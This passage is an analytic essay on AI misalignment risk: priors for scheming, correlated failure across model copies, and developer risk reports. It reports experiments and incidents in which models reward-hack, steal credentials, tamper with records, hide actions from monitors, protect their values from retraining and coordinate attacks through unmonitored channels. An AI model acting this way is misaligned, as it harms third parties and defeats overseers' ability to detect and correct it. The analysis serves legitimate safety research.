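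Carlsmith relied on a looser version of this argument and did not treat it as a proof. He said there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer and no clear reason why training would avoid them all, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He also gave reasons for a lower probability. Scheming may not be a good way to gain power, and the effort a schemer puts into working out how to behave could lower its score below that of a model that just does the task.

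Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion elsewhere. Of the mathematical functions that fit any set of training examples, far more give nonsense on new cases than get them right. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect trained networks to memorise their examples and fail at everything else, but they often do well on new cases. Training clearly isn't equally likely to produce every function that fits, so we can't infer how probable a schemer is directly from the number of possible scheming goals. Belrose and Pope suggested a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming arises spontaneously.

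Their objection resembles the reference class problem. Before treating possibilities as equally probable, someone has to decide how to divide them up, and different divisions give different answers. Dividing models by final goal gives many possible schemers, but dividing them by observable behaviour in training puts schemers and honest models in the same group, so counting groups can't show which is likelier.

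A defender of counting can answer that we should count settings of the weights. Functions that generalise well may correspond to many more settings than functions that memorise, in which case the count would correctly predict that networks generalise. This answers the objection, but it leaves no easy conclusion about schemers, because nobody has counted how many settings produce them. The dispute then depends on whether a far-sighted hidden goal is a simple addition to a capable model or an elaborate one that training would tend to gradually remove.

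Belrose and Pope's example seems to me decisive against the strict version of the counting argument.

Refuting the counting argument weakens the case for a high probability, but it does much less to establish a figure of 0.1%, because the probability then depends on the other evidence. Someone who rejects the argument and has no other evidence is left too uncertain to justify a figure as confident as 0.1%.

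### Inspecting the training

A developer can examine how it trained its model for anything that would reward bad behaviour. Anthropic argues that training gave Opus 4.6 no significant incentive towards dangerous coherent goals, because the practice tasks are too narrow to directly reward something like seeking power. Anthropic admits it has no crisp definition of "narrow", so it gave Opus 4.5 the code for every practice environment and asked it to score each one from 0 to 100 on how far it encouraged seeking power or pursuing open-ended goals in the wider world. No environment scored above 18.

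According to METR, the check failed to run on 4% of the environments, though Anthropic staff reviewed those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR also wanted the grader to be asked more explicitly about what the scoring in each environment rewards. The grader was the predecessor, Opus 4.5, so anyone who doubts that Opus 4.5 is trustworthy has some reason to doubt its scores. This evidence is therefore not fully independent of the continuity argument.

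Anthropic was more concerned about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick that defeats the task's purpose, such as writing a program that recognises the grader's checks and returns the expected answers. Earlier experiments had shown that a model that learns such tricks can start to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 did not hack rewards significantly more than earlier models, except for some over-eager behaviour when it operated a computer through the screen. METR replied that the clearly misaligned actions seen in testing were in some tension with the claim that training gave no bad incentives. METR took these actions as weak evidence that some misaligned goals were present.

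The April update sorts the possible causes of misalignment by whether an inspection could find them. If training rewards a bad behaviour directly, or rewards a mild one that then grows into something worse, the training data should contain signs of it. Other causes leave no such trace:

- A model may pick up a bad pattern in pretraining that later training fails to remove.
- It may draw a bad lesson from examples that are each harmless but unbalanced as a set.
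- It may already be misaligned and produce harmless-looking work on purpose.

Anthropic expects patterns left over from pretraining and lessons from unbalanced data to be less severe, because it sees no reason for them to be strategic or consistent across situations. A clean inspection therefore lowers the prior for some routes to misalignment but barely changes it for deliberate deception, the route Carlsmith's estimate is about.

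Even for the visible causes, nobody knows how sensitive the inspection is. Anthropic says it has not measured how well its checks on practice environments work. The checks found many faults in time to fix them but missed others, and Mythos Preview trained in environments with those faults. Without a detection rate, an inspector can say whether a clean result raises or lowers the prior, but not by how much.

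### Trying to make a misaligned model

Researchers also deliberately train misaligned models, usually to test detection methods on them. How hard these "model organisms" are to make also bears on the prior. If misalignment is hard to produce on purpose, it should be less likely to happen by accident.

Anthropic reports that it has produced misaligned models, but that small changes to its normal training have not readily led to coherent or subtle misalignment. One model that learned to hack rewards sometimes behaved unacceptably, but its bad behaviour varied between settings and did not seem to serve a single goal. Models that researchers had trained to lie about certain subjects usually admitted it when pressed. In another project, researchers used heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, and needed a further round of intensive training to stop it from readily confessing.

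These results support a low prior that a slight error will produce a capable, secretive schemer. They are weaker evidence about narrow or crude misalignment. Such experiments can also miss a model that hides its goal well, because a researcher who changes the training slightly and sees nothing wrong will record that the change did no harm. Most of the experiments used models between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were weaker than Opus 4.6. By April, Anthropic had written that the gap between those models and Mythos Preview significantly limited its confidence that the findings would still hold.

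In a later experiment, researchers trained a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, to hack rewards. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes how this "Hacker-Opus" behaved in simulations. One simulation copied a real incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hacker-Opus stole credentials, spread through the simulated computer cluster, looked for the answer key on Hugging Face and tried to take over the grader. In another simulation, it found notes from a previous agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the target appeared real and attacked anyway. The same model without the reward-hacking training never made an unauthorised attack.

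The two versions differ only in that extra training, so the comparison is good evidence that reward hacking can cause this kind of behaviour. The researchers tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents. The experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces a Hacker-Opus, because the researchers set out to make one. It gives the probability of misbehaviour given a lot of reward hacking, but a prior also depends on the probability that ordinary training contains that much.

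Hacker-Opus also fits badly with the view that bad behaviour is either harmless or obvious. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the Anthropic report that described the experiment, that the model still looked fairly well aligned when nothing in its situation suggested a grader or a reward. But when someone told it that they would check for reward hacking, it often tried to hide what it was doing or override the monitor.

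### Splitting the risk into parts

That report, which Anthropic published in August 2026, replaced the single question of whether a model has dangerous goals with a sum. It divides the risk from misalignment that arises without anyone intending it into three parts. Known misalignment is any form that Anthropic has reason to think its models probably have. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear over a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it needs conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each part,

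risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

The parts get their low ratings for different reasons:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low in combination with harm | – | Low |

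The split clears up an ambiguity in "the prior that this model is misaligned". If any standing tendency to cut corners against the user's wishes counts, the probability is close to 100%, because Anthropic has seen such behaviour. The figures of 0.1% and 25% make sense only for something much rarer and worse. A developer therefore has to say which kind of misalignment it means before it can give a useful prior. The Department of Energy's polygraph programme was ambiguous in the same way, because its target could mean espionage or any breach of the rules.

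It also shows where the prior matters most. The numbers here are again invented, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as 100. Known misalignment is certain but mild, so it contributes 100% × 0.1 × 20%, or 0.02. Context-dependent misalignment contributes 5% × 2 × 20%, also 0.02. Pervasive misalignment contributes 0.1% × 100 × 50%, or 0.05, for a total of 0.09. Raising the probability of pervasive misalignment from 0.1% to 5% would increase its contribution to 2.5 and multiply the total by about 28. Only the low probability keeps this contribution small, because Anthropic does not claim that the harm would be minor and makes only a weak claim about preventing it.

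Mowshowitz doubts even the weak claim. He argues that if pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has found it, the developer badly misunderstands its own model and probably hasn't prevented the harm either. In the example, accepting this argument would at most double the pervasive part, which is a small change compared with the effect of the prior. He also objects to treating context-dependent misalignment as the lesser danger, because the model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

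The probabilities in this sum are not priors in the strict sense, because Anthropic's case that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely draws on its tests of the current models as well as on predecessors and model organisms. Anyone who started from the report's "very low" and then updated on those tests would count them twice.

Nearly all of the ratings depend on the report's opening claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's monitoring. The continuity argument relies on the same premise about hiding. According to Mowshowitz, the report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

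### From "very low" to "low"

In July 2026 Anthropic again used a comparison to rate the alignment risk of a new model, Claude Opus 5, as very low. It had already given Claude Fable 5 the same rating, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning traits. Comparing a model with one at least as capable avoids the problem of a jump in capability, but any mistake in the old rating carries over to the new one.

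The August report raised the rating to "low". Anthropic thought its specific claims probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. In its later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures of incidents involving how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic did not report finding a model with a hidden goal.

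The incidents can be a reason to raise a risk rating even though no such model has been found, because they bear on whether anyone would have noticed one. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Nobody had been looking in the right place, so the models had not needed any skill at concealment.

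In the example of Opus 4.5, a clean record lowered a prior of 10% to 0.6%, assuming a 95% chance of noticing a misaligned model. If the incidents persuade someone that the chance was really 80%, the same record lowers the prior only to 2.2%. The estimate has almost quadrupled without any new evidence about how Opus 4.5 behaved. Learning that monitoring was less reliable than assumed makes a clean record weaker evidence for every model whose prior relies on one.

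It is hard to tell how large the change from "very low" to "low" was. Mowshowitz notes that the terms seem to have no strict definitions, and he would lean towards "medium". The report also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a flaw someone plants in the training data, as low, so the overall rating could hardly have been lower, whatever Anthropic concluded about accidental misalignment.

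### How much the choice of prior matters

Suppose a model passes a test, the pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, and three certifiers with different priors see the result:

| Prior | After one pass |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 1% |
| 25% | 6% |

If all three certifiers release a model only when the risk is below 0.5%, the first would release this one without a test, and the other two would refuse even after it passed. The certifier who began at 25% would need five such passes to become as confident as the first is after one. This assumes that a misaligned model that has passed some tests is still as likely to fail the next one, which is doubtful if every test misses the same thing.

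The certifiers may also disagree about the likelihood ratio, because how much a pass should reassure someone depends on what they fear. A person who starts at 25% because of Carlsmith's argument is worried about a misaligned model that deliberately behaves well in tests. If such a model would pass 90% as often as an aligned one, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, and a pass lowers the probability only from 25% to 23%.

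## Do all copies of a model share one disposition?

The figures for 10,000 instances that are either all misaligned or all sound rest on the assumption that every copy has the disposition of the weights. In one sense this must be true, because the weights determine what probabilities an instance gives for the next word after any text. Two instances with the same weights and the same text therefore produce the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. If the weights make an instance likely to falsify accounts whenever its instructions rule out an audit, every instance has that tendency, even one that is helping a student with French verbs and will never see any accounts.

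Copies with identical weights have identical dispositions, but they can behave differently because a disposition links conditions to behaviour, and the copies meet different conditions. The more similarly copies behave, the more a developer can learn about one by watching another, and the more they tend to fail together rather than one at a time.

### What differs between instances

Instances differ mostly in the text they are given. One customer's instructions may forbid what another's allow, and the conversation so far may include documents, complaints or the results of earlier steps. Some instances also read a memory file of notes from previous sessions. Instances can also have different tools, and one that can't send email can't leak a document by email, whatever its disposition. Even with the same text and tools, one randomly chosen early word can change everything after it.

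A company that fine-tunes its copy on its own examples changes the weights, so strictly speaking it now has a different model. A certificate for the original doesn't automatically cover the fine-tuned model.

Suppose 10,000 instances of the model that falsifies accounts each do one task, and one task in 1,000 rules out an audit. About ten instances will get such a task, and if the model falsifies accounts 30% of the time in that condition, about three will do it. The other 9,997 have exactly the same disposition as those three, whereas a security agency that found three thieves among 10,000 employees would conclude that the rest were probably honest.

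Real models can behave differently from one run to the next. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put leading models through simulated jobs, 20 times per model. In one, a fictional founder who is closing his company asks an AI agent on his laptop to deal with the investors, and the files show a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of its 20 runs. In other runs it refused to send a misleading notice, or warned the investors without telling the founder. An auditing model steered each simulation, so the conversations differed somewhat, but the scenario and the weights were the same. An evaluator who had run it once would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no tampering. Even with 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the tampering rate is wide, from 43% to 82%.

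Memory can make instances differ even more. Anthropic trained a model organism to put flaws into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. An instance with the same weights but a fresh file did honest work. Anthropic's alignment audit missed the problem, but its monitoring of the model's use caught it.

### Exchangeable but not independent

Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 instances with the same instructions and gives them tasks drawn at random from one pool. Nothing distinguishes one instance from another, so the evaluator should treat them as exchangeable in de Finetti's sense, which means that the number of failures matters but not which instances failed.

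Exchangeable instances need not be independent. If instance 17 falsifies its accounts, the evaluator has learned something about the weights, and instance 803 has the same weights. De Finetti's theorem describes this exactly. For a series that could go on indefinitely, anyone who treats the instances as exchangeable must reason as if there were a fixed but unknown failure rate p, with each instance failing independently at that rate:

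probability of k failures in n instances = average over p of [C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)]

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k instances fail, and the average weights each possible value of p by how probable the person thinks it is. For copies of a model, p depends on the model's parameters and the mix of tasks. The instances are independent only for someone who already knows p.

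Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model misbehaves in 20% of tasks, and that otherwise it never does. The chance that any one instance misbehaves on its task is then 0.2%. If the instances were independent, any given two would both misbehave one time in 250,000, and the chance that all 1,000 behave well would be 14%. Because they share one disposition, any given two both misbehave one time in 2,500, and the chance that all 1,000 behave well is 99%, because the model is probably sound. Once one instance misbehaves, the chance that the next one does too rises from 0.2% to 20%.

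The spy example had no such jump, because catching one employee said almost nothing about her colleagues.

Anthropic used the fixed-rate assumption in its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview. It argued that if the model ever tried to cause serious harm, it would probably try more than once, giving monitors several chances to catch it. The calculation treats attempts as independent given the fixed rate. The chance of exactly one attack in n opportunities is highest when the rate is 1/n, and even then it is only about 37% for large n. The rest of the time, the model would either not attack or attack at least twice.

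That figure supports the argument less well than it appears to. At the same rate, the model makes no attack 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time, so 58% of the cases with any attack have only one. Repeated attacks are more likely than a single one only when the model would make more than about 1.3 attacks on average.

Anthropic adds that a model would be unlikely to tune its rate so finely, and has some evidence for this. Models asked to take a harmless action at a chosen low rate could sometimes do so if the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness. In more realistic settings without one, the rate fell to zero. Anthropic could not fully rule out that a model had done badly on purpose.

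### How many independent tests are 1,000 instances worth?

The usual measure of how alike the members of a group are is the intraclass correlation, written r. Here each group is the set of instances of one model. If m is the average of p over all the models that the developer might have produced, then for a yes-or-no outcome

r = variance of p / (m × (1 − m))

When r is 1, every possible model either always misbehaves or never does, so observing one instance is enough to know how all the others behave. If all the possible models misbehave at the same rate, r is 0 and observing one instance doesn't help predict another. In the example with a 1% chance of a 20% rate, r is about 0.2.

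Correlation reduces what an average can show. If n outcomes each have variance v and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of N independent outcomes has variance v / N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outcomes that would be just as informative:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Intraclass correlation r | Effective size of 1,000 instances | Limit as instances are added |
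|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | about 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | about 91 | 100 |
| 0 | 1,000 | none |

Even a modest correlation between instances makes most of a large sample redundant. At r = 0.1, a million instances are equivalent to fewer than ten independent cases.

The small numbers from this formula apply to estimating m, the average behaviour of the models that this kind of training might produce, because a thousand runs of one model provide little information about the others. A certifier mostly cares about p, the misbehaviour rate of this particular model on this pool of tasks. All 1,000 runs count in full towards estimating p, because the runs are independent once p is fixed. The table is therefore less discouraging for certification than it looks.

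The formula does matter for a certifier when the tests come in clusters. Suppose the 1,000 runs cover 20 scenarios, with 50 runs each. Runs of the same scenario share far more than their weights, so the correlation within a scenario may be as high as 0.5. To estimate how the model behaves across scenarios, the evaluator should use the cluster size of 50 in the formula, which gives an effective sample size of 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 39. If every scenario always gave the same result, the effective size would be 20, the number of scenarios. Adding new scenarios would help much more than repeating old ones.

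### Alike in what?

In 2020 two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, debated the wider question of how similar the world's advanced AI systems will be to each other. Hubinger expected nearly all of them to be aligned or nearly all to be misaligned. He argued that training a system costs far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies instead of training a new system for each job. In his view, most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to compete, and those that do compete will copy a recipe that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. He also expected developers to use early systems to help build later ones, which should then have similar alignment.

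Shah answered that people should always specify how the systems are alike. He expected similar algorithms but different fine-tuning data, and he thought alignment depended significantly on the fine-tuning. His example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that people were already fine-tuning for different tasks. He still expected systems to end up similar in alignment, because people would work to align them rather than because their algorithms were the same.

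Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. In his view, once a system is general enough to do every task its owner needs, further fine-tuning or a well-chosen prompt only selects which task it does. Whether the system is really trying to do that task or pursuing some other goal was settled earlier. He granted that this picture fits a system that pursues some goal fairly coherently, and that he was quite uncertain about it. So the disagreement depends largely on whether a model has one aim behind all its tasks.

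They also disagreed about the effects of similarity. Hubinger thought that copies with the same hidden goal could easily coordinate and wait for the best moment to act, so nobody would get an early warning from a failed attempt. Shah pointed out that people are built very alike and still fail to cooperate, and that even identical systems can come into conflict if each cares about its own position. He also expected that some misaligned systems would be too incompetent to hide their misalignment, however similar they were.

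A second experiment by Lynch and colleagues shows how a model's conduct can change greatly while its aim stays much the same. They gave models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help run a surveillance system, and asked whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time when the prompt stated no consequence, 85.6% when it said developers would use non-compliant transcripts to train away non-compliance, and 16.7% when it said they would use compliant transcripts to train away compliance. Each percentage comes from 90 judgements.

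One sentence of context thus changed the model's error rate fivefold, even though its weights stayed the same. A single preference, to protect ethical refusals from being trained away, explains most of the difference, and it appears explicitly in some of the models' written reasoning. This fits Hubinger's view that context affects a model's behavior more than its preferences. The fraud scenario fits that view less well, because GPT-5.5 helped the founder hide the payment in some runs and worked against him in others. Neither experiment tests Shah's main point, because the researchers did no fine-tuning.

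The same experiment also suggests that a monitor trained similarly to the model it checks may share the fault it is supposed to catch. When the warning was present, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of judgements, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other developers. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so a different selection might have led another developer's models to make more errors.

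Models from one developer can also differ widely. In another of the simulated jobs, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in only 2, a gap too large to be chance. Both told their colleagues what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they had refined the scenario against particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. Even so, the gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is a reason not to assume that successive models share a disposition as copies of one model do.

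### Coherent, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

In its April update, Anthropic distinguishes two ways a model could be misaligned. A coherently misaligned model behaves like a single, broadly consistent agent, and misaligned calculations help produce most of what it does, even if it hides them. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves more like a collection of agents, at least one of them misaligned, and different conditions bring out different agents. It is genuinely aligned except under conditions that bring out a misaligned agent. These are the ends of a spectrum, and Anthropic's rough measure of coherence is the share of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned calculations.

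Anthropic considers coherent misalignment the more dangerous kind. If a large share of inputs triggers it, it is more likely to be triggered when the model could do the most harm. Many small misaligned actions can also add up, and an action in one conversation can prepare for a later action. Training is more likely to have penalised visible signs of a widespread fault, so one that survives is more likely to be well hidden. If a model instead misbehaves only rarely, and its instances fail independently, a developer can use some instances to check others.

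But coherent misalignment should also be easier to find, because an audit is more likely to include an input that reveals it. Anthropic therefore treats its audits as better evidence against coherent misalignment than against narrow misalignment. For the narrow kind, it relies more on monitoring the model's actual use inside the company.

Context-dependent misalignment can make copies' failures just as correlated as those of a coherent schemer, depending on how the triggers are distributed. Suppose 10,000 instances each do one task a day, and a trigger appears in one task in 1,000 on average. If the tasks are unrelated, about ten instances will meet the trigger on a typical day. If the trigger is a setting in a tool that every instance uses, none will meet it on most days, but all 10,000 will meet it and could fail together on the day someone changes the setting. The long-run average number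 of instances that meet the trigger each day can be the same in both cases.

Anthropic's August 2026 report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, defines misalignment at a still finer level, as a hidden property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context. Nobody has to be able to observe this property. The computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave.

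Under this definition, one instance can be misaligned while another with the same weights is not, because they are performing different computations. The definition is useful for describing an incident, but a certificate covers computations that no instance has performed yet. A certifier still has to assess the disposition by asking whether any conditions likely to arise in use would cause these weights to produce a misaligned computation.

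The August report also separates two ideas that "coherent" had combined in April. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, coherence is now whether the model is working towards a goal its developers would reject, and pervasiveness is how broad a range of inputs brings out the misalignment. A model that carelessly cuts corners everywhere would be pervasively but not coherently misaligned. The reverse would be true of a model that pursues a definite goal only when it works on a certain company's code.

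Mowshowitz objects that the narrow condition might simply be the model's belief that it is not being tested, or the chance of a large gain. He doubts that a classification that calls such cases "context-dependent" draws the line in the right place.

The objection exposes a problem with measuring the share of inputs on which a model misbehaves, because that share depends on which inputs one counts. This is the reference class problem again. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it might do so on none of the evaluators' inputs and on 95% of its inputs in real use, so its misbehavior could look either narrow or pervasive. For correlated failure, the relevant inputs are those in real use, where nearly every instance would meet the trigger.

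Anthropic's definitions partly address the objection. Suppose a model works out during a test that it should behave well because someone is watching. That calculation influences the output, so the model is already misaligned under the August definition, even though the output looks harmless. Such a model would be misaligned across a broad range of inputs, including tests. The objection still applies fully to a model that has no such thoughts during a test but behaves differently outside one. Inspecting that model's calculations during the test would not reveal the problem.

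The simulated jobs don't settle whether models behave this way. In 12 of its 20 runs at the AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Suspecting a test didn't prevent the sabotage, but 20 runs are too few to show much more, and the model may have suspected a test in some of the other 8 without writing it down.

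### Systematic and random errors

How far copies fail together also depends on whether a model's errors are systematic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had models attempt the same tasks repeatedly and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance its incoherence. If the right answer is 10 and a model's answers average 12 with a variance of 1, the squared bias is 4, the total error is 5 and the incoherence is 20%.

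Copies of a model share its bias but not its random scatter. In this example, averaging the answers of 100 instances would cut the variance from 1 to 0.01 and leave the squared bias at 4. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers made errors less incoherent, as the theory predicts. They note that combining answers may not be practical when a model takes irreversible actions. Incoherence is closely related to the intraclass correlation. If a model's biases on different questions average to zero, the correlation between two instances' errors on the same question is one minus the incoherence.

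The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open model Qwen3 on tasks that included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming, and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. Larger models had a smaller random share than smaller ones on easy tasks, but an equal or larger share on hard tasks. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

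Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be fairly good news for a developer with thousands of instances, because random errors are less likely to affect all of them at once. However, the finding is limited as evidence about misalignment. The method needs a known right answer, so it can't measure a hidden goal, and wrong answers to science questions are usually not deliberate. A systematic disposition that appears in one task in 1,000 would also add almost nothing to a model's total error, however harmful it was. The models date from the summer of 2025, and their successors do much longer tasks. That may make the result about long tasks more relevant, but the proportions may have changed.

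### When instances communicate

Instances that share weights and circumstances can fail together without any contact, and contact gives them another way to do so. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Anthropic's researchers later copied in their simulation with Hacker-Opus. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents (instances that work through long tasks with tools) on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from each other.

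About 1,200 of the agents found and used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that decided to stay out of it entirely.

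The timing suggests that participation spread through communication. It rose from about 20% to over 90% of agents on the board after one of them reported a breakthrough. If each agent had arrived at the idea separately, their starting times would probably have been more scattered. Agents also didn't need the same weights to join in, since about 95% of participants were instances of one internal OpenAI model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

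Shared weights probably still made the spread easier. Agents often seemed to understand very terse messages immediately, and METR suggests this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A message that persuades one instance is also likely to persuade others with the same weights and the same problem.

METR studied only agents that used the board, and many of these had received tasks that turned out to be impossible and were already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the internal model would attack someone in general. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol was in public use. Because there was far too much material for people to read, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6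 Sol to analyse it and found its analysis often unreliable. The broad counts deserve more confidence than the detailed findings about why individual agents joined.

Instances that share weights but don't communicate are independent given p, the probability that an instance misbehaves on a task. An evaluator can therefore estimate p from separate tests and predict how a large deployment will behave. If instances influence each other, knowing p is not enough. Suppose an isolated instance starts an attack once in 10,000 tasks, but an instance that reads an invitation from an attacker joins 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 isolated instances, with one task each, would show no attacks about 90% of the time. If 10,000 instances then did one task each while sharing a message board, there would be a 63% chance that at least one started an attack. If one did and the others all read its invitation,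 about 9,000 would join. The evaluator would have to test instances in groups, or at least show them messages from other instances, to discover this.

Three months before the incident, Anthropic had argued that misalignment would have trouble spreading among instances of Mythos Preview inside the company, because they communicate mostly through text that monitors or employees can read. If an unusual idea reached hundreds of instances over a few days, someone would probably notice, and the first attempt to spread it might fail and expose it. Anthropic recognised that models might find unmonitored channels or write in ways people couldn't interpret, but rated the remaining risk as low.

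The OpenAI incident makes that rating harder to accept for agents in general, because hundreds of them coordinated for days through a channel nobody had meant to provide. It doesn't directly refute Anthropic's argument, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test and the argument concerned ordinary work inside Anthropic under its own safeguards. But Anthropic had also said that its main system for monitoring internal use did not cover most of its evaluations.

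Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* notes that, apart from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, AI companies' risk reports had not explicitly discussed this danger. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, expects the danger to grow as models become more capable and as developers give them lasting memory and access to more of a company's information. Memory and access each give one instance another way to change the text that other instances receive.

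## What changes when every copy can fail at once?

Instances of a model can all be misaligned at once, even if they never communicate, because they run the same weights. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being a spy, and a developer runs 10,000 instances of a model with a 0.1% prior probability of being misaligned. This comparison assumes that every instance fully shares the disposition of the weights, although real copies behave less uniformly.

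| | 10,000 employees | 10,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad actors | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 316 |
| Chance of none | 1 in 22,000 | 99.9% |
| Chance of more than 20 | 0.16% | 0.1% |
| Chance of 10,000 | practically zero | 0.1% |

The averages are equal, but the standard deviation, which measures how far the number tends to be from the average, is a hundred times larger for the model. In the agency, 10,000 separate chances largely even out, so there are between 4 and 16 spies 96% of the time. The chance of no spies is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%. With the model there is only one chance, and its outcome applies to every instance.

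### How harm grows with the number of bad actors

Whether the difference matters depends on how harm grows with the number of bad actors. Suppose each bad actor disables the appointment system of one clinic, which costs $10,000 to fix. The agency should expect 10 × $10,000 = $100,000 of harm. The developer faces a 0.1% chance of $100 million of harm, so its expected harm is also $100,000. When harm is proportional to the number of bad actors, shared failure doesn't change the expected harm.

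Now suppose the $10,000 figure holds only while nearby clinics can take the patients. If more than 50 clinics fail at once, patients have nowhere to go and the cost rises to $100,000 per clinic. The agency's expected harm stays at $100,000, because its chance of having more than 50 spies is negligible. The developer's expected harm rises to 0.1% of $1 billion, or $1 million. This case is worth taking seriously because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can reach several sectors at once.

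The comparison reverses if one bad actor is enough to cause the disaster. Suppose all 10,000 have access to the same secret, and the first leak does all the damage. The agency then has a 99.995% chance of a leak, while the developer's chance is 0.1%, about a thousand times lower. If a disaster takes several bad actors working at once, the agency is more exposed when the number needed is 21 or fewer, and the developer is more exposed above that.

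Insurers call the danger of many claims arriving at once accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes several forms of it for AI, including a single point of failure and an outside trigger that affects separate deployments. In the example, an insurer with enough money for 20 failures would run short about equally rarely whether it covered the employees or the model. When it did run short, it would usually be by one or two claims with the employees, but by 9,980 with the model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) raises the same concern about banks, which might be unable to bear the combined failures of many agents even though each agent looks acceptable by itself.

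### Rare triggers and large numbers of uses

A model with context-dependent misalignment may do no harm until something rare sets it off. Suppose a model does harm once in a million uses on average, and uses are independent given that rate. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has only a 1% chance of seeing the harm. Over a million uses, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 63%

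and over three million it is 95%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same figures to show that a model with a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average. About 37% of days would have none, and some would have two or more.

The 63% risk applies to a model known to have this disposition. If "one in a million" is instead the probability that the model is misaligned at all, and a misaligned model would misbehave on its first use, then a million uses are no more likely to include a failure than one use.

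A certifier usually faces both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the model is disposed to fail once in a million uses on average, and that otherwise it is sound. The chance of at least one failure in a million uses is then 0.1% × 63%, or 0.063%. More use raises this towards 0.1% but never above it, because running a sound model more often doesn't make it misaligned. By contrast, if each employee of an agency independently has a 0.1% chance of being a spy, the agency's chance of employing at least one is 63% with 1,000 employees and keeps rising towards certainty as it hires more.

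### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

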